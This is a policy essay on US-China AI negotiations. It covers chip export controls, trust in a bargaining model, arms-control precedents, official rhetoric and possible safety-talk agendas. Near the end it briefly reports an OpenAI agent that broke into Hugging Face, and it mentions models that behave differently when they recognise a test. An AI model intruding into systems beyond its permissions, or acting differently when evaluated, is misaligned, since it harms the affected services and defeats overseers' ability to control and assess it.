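| After the tightening | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| After the tightening, if Beijing expects home-made chips to make up the loss | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |

Pressure therefore helps unless it drives China's trust below 0.33. In the earlier example about beliefs, one control reduced that trust from 0.70 to 0.61. With the payoffs used here, China would refuse to sign before that control but would sign after it. Loosening the control would help only if trust recovered to at least 0.75.

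The last row shows how the plan can fail. If Beijing expects its own chips to bring its outside option back to 30, and Washington still offers only 30, China signs only if it is certain that the United States will keep its word. Washington could offer 40 again, but then the controls would have gained Washington nothing, and Beijing would trust the United States less than before.

How soon China expects to recover also matters. Suppose the agreement would last ten years. If China's outside option stayed at 10 for five years and then returned to 30, it would average 20, and China would need trust of 20/30, or 0.67, to sign. If the recovery took eight years, the average would be 14 and the trust needed would be 0.47. If China's trust were 0.61, it would refuse in the first case and sign in the second.

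### How fast Chinese chips are improving

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's best current chip has about half the computing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. China's chipmakers cannot buy the machines that print the smallest circuits, so Huawei has to use larger chips and connect more of them.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to the processor, is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the US rule of December 2024 cut off the supply, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028, little more than it will make this year and roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese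 memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still no more than 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

On these estimates, China's chips would not restore its outside option this decade if that option depends on matching the United States. But China may not need parity, because a tenfold increase in its own chip supply would let it train and run much better models than it can today, and Beijing may value that more than its rank.

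Chinese demand for domestic chips is growing quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion this year. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei's chips in April. According to Epoch AI, an earlier attempt to train a DeepSeek model on them failed even with Huawei's engineers present, so the move would be a considerable change.

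The Washington-based Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) supports the controls because they delay China and raise its costs. Delay helps American security, but it gives Washington bargaining power only if Beijing expects the delay to last. The Chinese scholar who called catching up "only a matter of time" would presumably advise Beijing to wait rather than make concessions.

### Moonshot and the loss of rented chips

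The November rule gives an early indication of the harm that further tightening could do to Chinese AI developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI (Zhipu) had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

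If each new Moonshot model improved on the last by as much as before, doubling the interval between models would halve the pace of progress. At that pace, it would take nearly two years to reach McGuire's forecast of 18 months. But the forecast applies to a complete loss of access, and the rule still allows smaller rentals and licensed ones. The newspaper's sources are also anonymous, and a company that is late with a product has a reason to blame Washington.

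Part of the delay is unrelated to chips. Z.AI had already missed its schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. The Business Times also reports that Z.AI has released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, which the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. The shortage therefore seems both to slow Chinese companies and to push them towards more efficient methods.

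We cannot tell from a loss of computing power whether Beijing will concede anything. Moonshot would benefit from an agreement that restored its access to chips, but the party leadership decides whether to make one, and it has accepted heavy costs for Chinese companies by keeping the H200 out.

### Better algorithms and scarce computing power

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on December 4 that better algorithms account for a large part of the recent growth in what AI models can do, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). He still considers computing power important for AI research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting feedback. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some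 that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

American controls cannot stop China from assembling enough computing power for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is a problem for the view that the controls give the United States leverage. About 30,000 H100s could complete the run in 100 days at 40% of their top speed. On paper, that much computing power is only 3% or 4% of Huawei's output for 2026. The November rule does make it impractical to rent the computing power abroad without a licence, since the run would take more than ten years on 760 H200s.

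But companies need computing power for much more than the final training run. Researchers also use it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

In this model, a company with the same staff as its rival but a tenth of the computing power progresses at about 35% (0.1^0.45) of the rival's pace. A gap this large is realistic for some companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

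If Chinese developers relied only on their own research, a pace of 35% would put them nearly eight months further behind every year. Instead, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. The exponents are assumptions, and some Chinese companies have far more chips than Zhipu, but Chinese developers have evidently gained a good deal from published research, distillation and American chips. Better algorithms thus reduce the pressure from chip controls mostly to the extent that they spread to China. If American companies keep their methods secret and prevent distillation, the controls will have more effect.

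### When China applies pressure too

In the bargaining example, only the United States applies pressure. China's rare-earth controls in 2025 showed that it can also make having no agreement worse for Washington. Suppose Chinese countermeasures cut the American outside option from 50 to 30, while the chip controls keep China's at 10. The surplus is now 60, so the United States gets 60 from an agreement and China gets 40, the same shares as before either side applied pressure.

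China would then need trust of only 10/40, or 0.25. Both countries would have more reason to sign, but only because both would be worse off without an agreement. Each round of pressure may also reduce trust, and the two sides may use their bargaining power to get each other's restrictions lifted, as they did in the truce of autumn 2025, which contained nothing on AI safety.

### Why the stronger side would keep the agreement

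The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state may refuse a settlement it likes today because the other side will have reason to break it later and no authority can enforce it. The problem is especially severe when power is shifting, because a state growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to remain content with its present share.

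Maximum pressure would deliberately shift power toward the United States. In the example, China accepts 30 and the United States gets 70. Suppose the American lead then grows until the United States could expect 75 without the agreement. It would do better to leave, or to threaten to leave and demand new terms. If Beijing foresees this, it will trust the United States less, even if it regards American motives as purely defensive. McGuire does not explain why the United States would keep complying from a position of strength, only why a weak China would.

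American leaders might keep the agreement because they feared losing control of their own AI, or because China could still retaliate with rare earths. If the threat of retaliation mattered, some Chinese bargaining power would help an agreement last. Inspections would help too. If they warned China of a breach early enough for it to save 5 instead of nothing, the trust it needed after the tightening would fall from 0.33 to 0.20.

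However, inspection may be getting harder. On the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because a government could hide a smaller training run more easily. Another commenter replied that training the strongest models probably still takes more than 10²⁶ operations.

The commitment problem also gives Washington a reason never to lift the controls. If it lifted them in return for China's signature, China's outside option would return to 30, and Beijing could demand 40 instead of 30. American law is another obstacle to such a trade. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits such controls to real national security concerns and specific foreign policy aims, and that Washington historically never treated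 them as bargaining chips. The suspension of the affiliates rule in 2025 broke with that practice. But an official who has told Congress that a chip endangers national security will find it hard to explain why a Chinese promise makes it safe.

Washington could offer China rented computing power instead of chips, because a provider can end a rental at any time but a chip shipped to China stays there. This would be a safer concession for the United States than chip sales, but a less valuable one for China, which would worry about losing access. The two sides could also exchange small concessions, so that neither would lose much if the other failed to reciprocate.

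Fearon described another obstacle in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). When states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before they sign. A limit on AI might fix the two countries' positions for years. A Chinese leader who expected China to have better chips in 2030 could reasonably prefer to wait until then to negotiate.

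### The missile sanctions of 1991 to 1994

The United States has withheld technology from China before to try to restrain its missile exports. In 1987 it and six allies had set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China was not a member, and its companies were helping Pakistan acquire the M-11, a missile close to that limit. In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies and blocked exports of satellites and high-speed computers to China. The satellite ban mattered because China wanted to earn money by launching satellites for foreign customers.

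Beijing responded within months. When Secretary of State James Baker visited in November 1991, Chinese leaders told him they would observe the regime's guidelines if Washington lifted the sanctions. China confirmed this in writing in February 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions in March.

In September 1992 Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighter aircraft to Taiwan. China regarded this as a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales, and stopped attending talks among the five major powers on arms sales to the Middle East. Around the end of the year, according to American intelligence reports, it shipped complete M-11s to Pakistan. China denied breaking its own promise, arguing that the M-11's advertised range of just under 300 kilometres put it outside the guidelines, but the missile could fly further with a lighter warhead.

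In August 1993, President Bill Clinton imposed new sanctions that again affected satellites. He based them on transfers of missile parts because proof that complete missiles had been transferred would have required harsher penalties, and officials disagreed about the evidence. China's first reaction fits the spiral account: a deputy foreign minister told the American ambassador that Beijing might have to reconsider its commitment to the regime. Meanwhile, American satellite makers lobbied Clinton to let their exports resume.

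In a clearer agreement with the United States in October 1994, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The words "inherently capable" settled the argument over the M-11 in Washington's favour. The United States lifted the sanctions the following month.

China then complied in part. It seems to have stopped sending complete M-11s to Pakistan, but Chinese companies continued to supply parts and expertise that helped Pakistan build its own missiles. In November 2000, Beijing made a broader promise not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Less than a year later, Washington sanctioned another Chinese company over sales to Pakistan. China published its own export rules for missile technology in 2002.

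Pressure therefore produced concessions, and the wording of China's promises became more precise over time. Twice within four years, Washington imposed sanctions with a clear demand and lifted them when China agreed to it. But an American decision on Taiwan probably undid much of the first promise, and Chinese companies could still profit from sales that their government had disowned.

An AI limit would be a much larger concession for China than the missile promises, because it would restrict China's own capabilities and not only its exports. Satellites and fast computers were valuable in 1991, but Chinese leaders did not think the balance of power depended on them. China also had little to withhold from American industry at the time. Violations of an AI limit would be harder to detect, because a training run can take place in a data centre that looks like any other, while a shipment of missiles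 leaves traces in ports and on roads.

### China's wider record on arms control

McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, and the missile case partly supports him. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Such strategists would advise against any limit that a stronger United States proposed.

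The record also includes cases he leaves out. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which allows international inspectors into its chemical plants. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, accepting a limit that made it harder to catch up with the United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 tests to China's 45. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and Washington has questioned whether China has stopped testing completely. The test ban applied equally to all countries, and many of them put diplomatic pressure on China, which may have made the ban easier to accept than a limit designed in Washington.

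McGuire's comparison with the Soviet Union does not clearly support maximum pressure either. The American lead was greatest just after the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1946 Washington proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. Moscow refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The first agreement to cap long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

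The 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles is better evidence that pressure works. The United States began to place new missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. It came back in 1985, and two years later both countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of this type. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power is an obvious alternative explanation. The case also differs from the chip controls because Washington had offered from the start to give up its new missiles if Moscow gave up its own, and McGuire would not make China a similar offer.

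## Choosing words, timing and agenda when trust is low

When the United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe in 1983, Moscow knew what it could do to have them removed. Washington has set no such condition for most of the chip controls, so Chinese officials have to work out the purpose of each one to decide how to respond. If Washington fears that the chips will reach the Chinese army, Beijing can offer proof of who uses them, or accept the loss and adapt. If Washington is punishing China, Beijing can change the conduct it objects to, or retaliate to discourage a repeat. If Washington plans to trade the control for something, Beijing should make an offer, perhaps after restricting something that American companies need. What American officials say about a control can therefore affect how Beijing responds, even if Beijing believes little of it.

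### Why an assurance changes so little

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk is enough to coordinate when both sides want the same thing. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can settle who goes first with a wave, because neither gains by misleading the other. Cheap talk persuades much less when the listener suspects bad intentions, because a speaker with bad intentions would say the same thing.

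The invented numbers from the earlier example show how much less. A chip control had raised China's belief that the United States is hostile from 0.30 to 0.39. That left its trust at 0.61, below the 0.67 it needed to keep an agreement. Suppose an American official now says that Washington has no wish to hold China down. A security-minded government would always say this, and a hostile one would say it nine times out of ten. China's belief in hostility becomes

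(0.39 × 0.9) / (0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 1) ≈ 0.37.

Trust rises only to 0.63, which is still too low.

A hostile remark has a much larger effect. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that officials of a hostile government would boast in public about keeping China down, and a 0.1 probability that officials of a security-minded government would do so out of carelessness or to please voters. One such boast would raise China's estimate of the probability that the government is hostile from 0.39 to about 0.66. China could react this unevenly without being touchy, because governments have good reasons to hide hostile aims, which makes an admission more informative than a denial.

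An assurance can achieve more if it explains an action and Beijing can check the explanation. The November 2026 rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which fits the claim that Washington is worried about powerful AI, not Chinese business in general. An official who points to the exemption gives Beijing something to verify, unlike one who only repeats that the rule protects national security.

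### "As large of a lead as possible"

On September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. In technologies such as advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal has no limit, and a country can pursue it by advancing faster or by slowing its rival down. Chinese officials trying to decide whether Washington wanted security or wanted to hold China back could conclude that Sullivan saw no difference between the two.

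Sullivan later described a narrower policy. In an April 2023 speech, he said Washington was protecting its most important technologies with "a small yard and high fence", and denied that this was a technology blockade. "Small yard" was a claim about scope, which anyone could check by reading the rules, so it was more credible than a claim about motives but also easier to disprove. Washington widened the controls that October and again in 2024.

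Xi responded in Lima in November 2024, telling Biden that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue. He objected to the restrictions themselves, so keeping them narrow might not have satisfied him. Sullivan's words may have confirmed Xi's existing view of American aims, but Xi still agreed to the nuclear statement at the same meeting.

### Four explanations for one chip

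The H20 is a clearer example of official statements undermining a policy, because American officials gave several incompatible explanations of their policy on the chip within four months. In April 2025 they blocked sales out of concern that the Chinese military would use the chip to develop AI, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. Washington later reversed the decision, and on July 15 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained why on television. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) quotes him as saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and that the H20 was only the fourth-best chip.

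Eight days later, Lutnick gave two more explanations in another interview. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm* (2025), he said Washington had offered to lift the control if China loosened its limits on rare-earth magnets. He also said the president had decided China could buy the chips "if things are going well with China".

| Purpose of the control | Sensible Chinese response | American explanation that supports this reading |
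|---|---|---|
| Security | Show who uses the chips, or adapt | April: the Chinese military might use the H20 |
| Keeping China dependent | Refuse the chip and build a substitute | July 15: developers should become "addicted" |
| Bargaining | Trade something for access | July 23: chips in exchange for magnets |
| Reward and punishment | Stay on good terms, or avoid relying on the chip | July 23: sales while relations go well |

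Beijing responded as if it believed the second explanation. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and that three agencies then stepped up efforts to promote Chinese chips. The internet regulator told large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new orders for the H20 until a security review was complete. The planning commission asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

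Lutnick's words probably did not cause this by themselves. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the internet regulator asked companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In May 2026 Chinese customs reportedly banned a third chip, the 5090D V2, while Nvidia's chief executive was in the country with Trump (Tom's Hardware, *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*). Customs also blocked the H200 for most of that year. No comparable insult seems to have preceded these decisions, and all of them helped Chinese chipmakers. Officials who wanted to protect Huawei might also have preferred to tell a newspaper that they were offended, rather than give that reason.

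Still, the interview probably helped the Chinese officials who opposed buying the H20, because those who argued that the chip was a trap could now quote the American commerce secretary. Lutnick most likely hastened a refusal that Beijing was already inclined to make.

Lutnick had a safer explanation. In the second interview he compared the H20 to Huawei's best chip, which implies that selling the H20 would add little to what China could already make. That is a security argument for allowing the sale, and it need not insult anyone in Beijing. But Lutnick was also speaking to Americans who thought the sale was too generous, and the boast about addiction made it sound tough. An official who loosens a control will often face this conflict, because the words that win approval at home can spoil the effect of the change abroad.

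### Bessent on rivalry and cooperation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handles both AI policy and economic relations with China, so Beijing has reason to study his words. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why China wanted to discuss AI guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

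The Chinese news site Guancha's report on the June speech, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), accuses Bessent in its headline of talking wild nonsense and quotes his claim that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. That claim summarizes the leverage account, but saying it in public could make the leverage less effective, because China would then seem to admit weakness by agreeing to talks. Beijing had already offered a more dignified reason in May, when a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China and the United States should work together as two major AI powers.

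The first AI meeting still took place, 11 days after Gonzalez's report. Talk of a race did not keep Beijing away, though it may have limited what the delegations were willing to discuss.

Bessent chose more balanced language in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the AI dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" but also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He repeated that the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple". Xi had rejected that formula in an April 2024 call with Biden, saying that American measures against Chinese technology were creating risks.

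One advantage of such a speech over a friendlier one is that a new control contradicts less of it. The Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access six days later. Bessent doesn't seem to have warned of it in the speech, and Chinese ministries accused Washington of departing from what the leaders had agreed. In 2023 Biden told Xi at Woodside that the United States would keep restricting its advanced technologies. After a statement like that, Beijing can object to the next rule but can hardly say that Washington promised not to issue one.

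### What accusations and criticism do to opinion

An accusation of bad faith may do more harm than ordinary hostile language. Schweinberger tested this in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes* with 4,181 people in the United States and China in November 2020. Respondents read that their country was considering a trade agreement with another country. Some read that this partner had kept its earlier trade promises, others that it had broken them, and a control group read nothing about its record. Schweinberger also varied whether the partner was an ally, an adversary, an unnamed country, or the other country in the survey (China or the United States). Respondents then rated their support for signing from −3 to +3.

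Among Americans, a record of broken promises lowered average support much more than a record of kept promises raised it. The Chinese results were similar but less lopsided. In both countries, broken promises also made the partner seem less trustworthy. For Americans, broken promises mattered more than whether the partner was an ally. When Americans read nothing about the partner's record, they supported an agreement with an ally more than one with China (about 1.6 against 1.1). When they read that the partner had broken its promises, support fell to about 0.4 for an ally and −0.1 for China, a difference that could be due to chance. Support for an agreement with an ally thus fell by about 1.2 points, more than twice the ally's original lead over China.

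In every version of the text, the partner also pledged to honour the new agreement, but this evidently did not make up for a bad record. The experiment can't isolate the pledge's effect, since all respondents read it, but the result is what we would expect if people give little credence to pledges from an unreliable partner.

In a second experiment, respondents chose between pairs of trade agreements with partners whose records differed in several fields. A feature that made no difference would appear in the chosen agreement about half the time.

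| Partner's record in | Chinese respondents: broken promises | Chinese respondents: kept promises | Americans: broken promises | Americans: kept promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade** | 38% | 63% | 44% | 58% |
| **Military affairs** | 45% | 56% | 45% | 55% |
| **Human rights** | 45% | 56% | 45% | 54% |

Broken promises in one field therefore reduced support for cooperation in another. If the same is true of AI, China's slow delivery of rare earths could weaken American support for an AI agreement, and a chip rule that seems to break a promise could weaken Chinese support. Vague agreements increase this risk because each side can later accuse the other of breaking them. A joint statement on AI that explicitly left export controls aside would be less inspiring than one about a new spirit of cooperation, but harder to break.

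Criticism that doesn't allege a broken promise seems to matter less. Gueorguiev's two surveys of Chinese internet users in 2021 randomly split respondents into three equal groups. One group read that Western governments often criticise China's human rights record, another read about criticism of its economic policies, and the third read that Western governments mix criticism with praise for reducing poverty. Respondents then chose an explanation for the criticism. Those who read about human rights were more likely than those who read about economic policy to say that the West misunderstood China. Mixing praise with criticism made people less likely to suspect that the West wanted to contain China, but the difference was clear only in the second survey.

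Chinese official language had no more effect. Gueorguiev showed some respondents Xi's phrase that the East is rising and the West declining, and showed others his call to reject zero-sum thinking. Neither changed how hawkish people were or how they understood the rivalry, which about 80% saw as mainly economic. Both messages were familiar slogans, so something new and specific, such as Lutnick's interview, might still have an effect. But Steinberg and Tan found that one sentence about actual American tariffs changed people's opinions. Together the experiments suggest that Chinese respondents care more about what Washington has done than about its tone.

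Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe studied how Chinese people respond to tough talk by their own government, using one experiment about an imagined crisis and another that reminded respondents of real events. They found that people approved of vague threats, as described earlier, and accepted restraint more readily if the government promised to succeed later. The Commerce Ministry's conditional threat of November 2026 fits this pattern, because it sounded firm and left Beijing free to do nothing. If American officials treated such a threat as a decision, they could make it harder for Beijing to hold back. But Weiss and Dafoe asked about territorial disputes, and people may care less about chips.

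### The case for reassurance

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Washington can compete with China and still reassure it. They accept that export controls have slowed China down, but expect it to have very powerful AI eventually. They are most concerned with how Beijing interprets the American lead in the meantime. If Chinese leaders think Washington will use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule, they may neglect safety, merge their AI companies into a single national champion or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. Without that fear, they would be freer to take precautions.

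Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to signal that it doesn't mean to destabilise China's government. A statement would be easy to make, and the next president could abandon it. Their more promising idea is that the United States should pay to repair security flaws in widely used open-source software, which would protect people everywhere. A government that planned to break into Chinese computers would rather keep such flaws secret and exploit them, so repairing them would be some evidence that Washington has no such plan, and it would give China no chips. The evidence would be imperfect, because the repairs also protect American companies and Washington could keep the most useful flaws secret.

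Events have partly supported Brundage and Werner's April 2025 essay. They thought Trump's taste for deals might open a way to cooperate with Beijing, and the dialogue and incident channel followed the next year, but without much American reassurance. Bessent was warning about a Chinese victory the month the dialogue began. The steps taken so far therefore do not seem to depend on the reassurance they recommend, though a verified limit might still require it.

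### Pausing new controls before a meeting

Washington could also keep the controls but change when it introduces them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published 17 days before the first AI meeting, advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue and asks for calmer language about rivalry. She also criticizes Beijing, which she says had not published a clear agenda and had left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

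A short delay would usually do little harm. The November 2026 rule gave data centres 90 days to obtain licences, so issuing it two weeks later would have added less than a sixth to the time they already had. A delay would also spare Chinese negotiators from having to justify meeting Americans who had just restricted Chinese companies. The benefit is uncertain, though. Beijing went ahead with its meetings after the rules of October 2023 and November 2026, so a delay could only have improved the discussions themselves, which outsiders can't observe.

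If the leaders meet often, pausing new rules before each meeting could leave little time to issue any. Trump and Xi met in late September and on November 19, 2026, and expected to meet again in mid-December. If Washington had issued no new rules in the month before each meeting, it would have had a little over three weeks that autumn to issue one. Companies that knew about the pause could also use it to stock up. In 30 days, 10,000 rented H200s could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and get most of the way through training a second one.

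A fixed pause of perhaps two weeks would limit both risks. Early signs of failure would be a jump in chip orders or rentals whenever a pause began, or Beijing postponing the next round each time it learned that a rule was coming.

### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes the fullest case for separating the two subjects. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two governments meet to compare methods and learn how seriously each takes a given danger. Neither has to trust the other's intentions, because a delegation's answers to detailed questions about testing soon show whether it has thought about a risk.

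He concludes that Washington must not loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Making AI safe is long and difficult, and he thinks a government that did it half-heartedly as a favour to another would do it badly. He also thinks the Americans should leave if Chinese officials only want to bargain over chips. McGuire, who wants much tighter controls, would also keep the controls out of the talks.

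Keeping chip controls out of AI talks has the best record so far, since the September 2026 talks reportedly left the controls aside and led to agreement on the incident channel. It also requires the least trust. But Beijing still objects to the controls even when Washington takes them off the agenda. Chinese delegates raised them in Geneva in 2024, when no other official meeting on AI gave them the opportunity. In 2026 the AI talks took place alongside trade consultations, where the Chinese side could complain about chips to the officials responsible. Holding the two sets of talks together makes it easier to accept leaving chips out of the AI talks, but it also makes it easier to tie progress on one issue to the other.

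Separation could also keep cooperation limited. China would gain better safety methods from the talks but none of the chips it has asked for, and Sheehan himself treats binding agreements as a bonus. The approach would be failing if China's public accounts of two rounds in a row dealt mostly with American restrictions, if its technical experts stopped coming, or if American delegates asked how Chinese companies test for a particular danger and got the same general answer each time.

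### Trading relief for a verified limit

A government that wants more than an exchange of methods may have to offer more in return. Xi asked for looser chip controls in September 2026, so Washington could offer them in exchange for a verified limit on AI.

Sheehan's objection is weaker here than for safety work in general. A company has to want to do safety research to do it well, but it can follow a computing limit grudgingly, as long as inspectors can measure how much computing it uses. The bigger problem is the order of events, because the US can't take back chips that have reached China if China later breaks its promise. The exchange of H20 sales for rare earths is a warning, because more than a year later, rare earth shipments were still below the level Washington wanted.

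The two governments could test the inspections before any chips moved. Brundage and Werner recommend the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, two years before a treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force. In an AI equivalent, inspectors from both countries might try to measure the computing done in one ordinary data centre on each side. Neither government would lose chips or secrets if the test failed.

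Washington could also offer something other than chips, such as access to American customers. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, notes that American companies use many Chinese models and that Washington is moving towards restricting them. He proposes safety tests for models from any country, with auditors to certify those that pass. Access to the American market would be valuable to Chinese developers, and Washington could withdraw it if a model proved dangerous. But certification would cover only the models that companies release, so it would not show what either country was training in secret.

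Any trade of this kind gives both governments a reason to invent new restrictions so they have more to give up. One early sign would be a sudden set of controls, shortly before negotiations, with no obvious security purpose. Another would be China accepting the first chips and then delaying the first inspection. If Chinese customs kept turning the chips away, as with the H200, Washington would have offered something Beijing didn't want.

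### Starting with topics that give little away

Technical talks on AI safety can help a rival build stronger AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. Developers use feedback from human raters to make a model behave better, but the same method can train it to follow party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can help someone train it to do so. Research into the inner workings of models has sometimes inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips. RAND suggests starting with safer subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from China's experience, because China's AI regulations already required companies to report incidents.

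RAND's main precedent comes from nuclear weapons. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent unauthorised launches. It helped that experts from the two countries already knew each other. Similar sharing with China and Pakistan failed, partly because there had been little earlier contact. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. China could likewise be tempted to use AI in more dangerous military roles if the AI were safer.

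Siddiqui and colleagues looked for suitable topics by comparing 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. They found the strongest agreement on making AI reliable and telling users how it works, and only moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities. For example, American developers tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while a Chinese testing body treated hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, like gambling or pornography. The topics that are easiest to agree on are therefore not closely related to the dangers that make an agreement urgent. The comparison is also partly out of date, because it relies heavily on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked.

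Xiao would sort the agenda by type of risk. She thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals is the most promising place to start, because both governments fear it. Effects on children and employment are even less sensitive. Failures of advanced models are a harder topic, but she thinks the two countries could compare tests and ways of reporting incidents.

Specialists at a Brookings discussion in October 2026 also favoured starting small, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Sheehan was more willing to discuss technical questions, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when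 it recognises a test.

RAND's caution has become less persuasive as Chinese models have improved, because China has less to learn from the US. The two governments already plan to go further than RAND advised by comparing their methods for testing advanced models. China can also help the US. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. But a lead of a few months could still matter if AI progress speeds up, so Sheehan's rule of thumb seems sensible, which is that he would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

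The incident channel is the best test of whether talks on modest topics can produce results. Xiao fears that one country's AI failure could look like a deliberate attack to the other. A message saying it was an accident would not be convincing on its own, because an attacker would send the same message. The sender would have to include evidence, such as records of what the system did, and might reveal secrets by doing so. Officials could agree in advance on what evidence to send, and practise with an invented incident. Xiao suggests beginning with named contact points in the relevant agencies. If neither government has named any after two or three rounds of talks, or if they have never exchanged a test message, the channel is unlikely to work in a real emergency.
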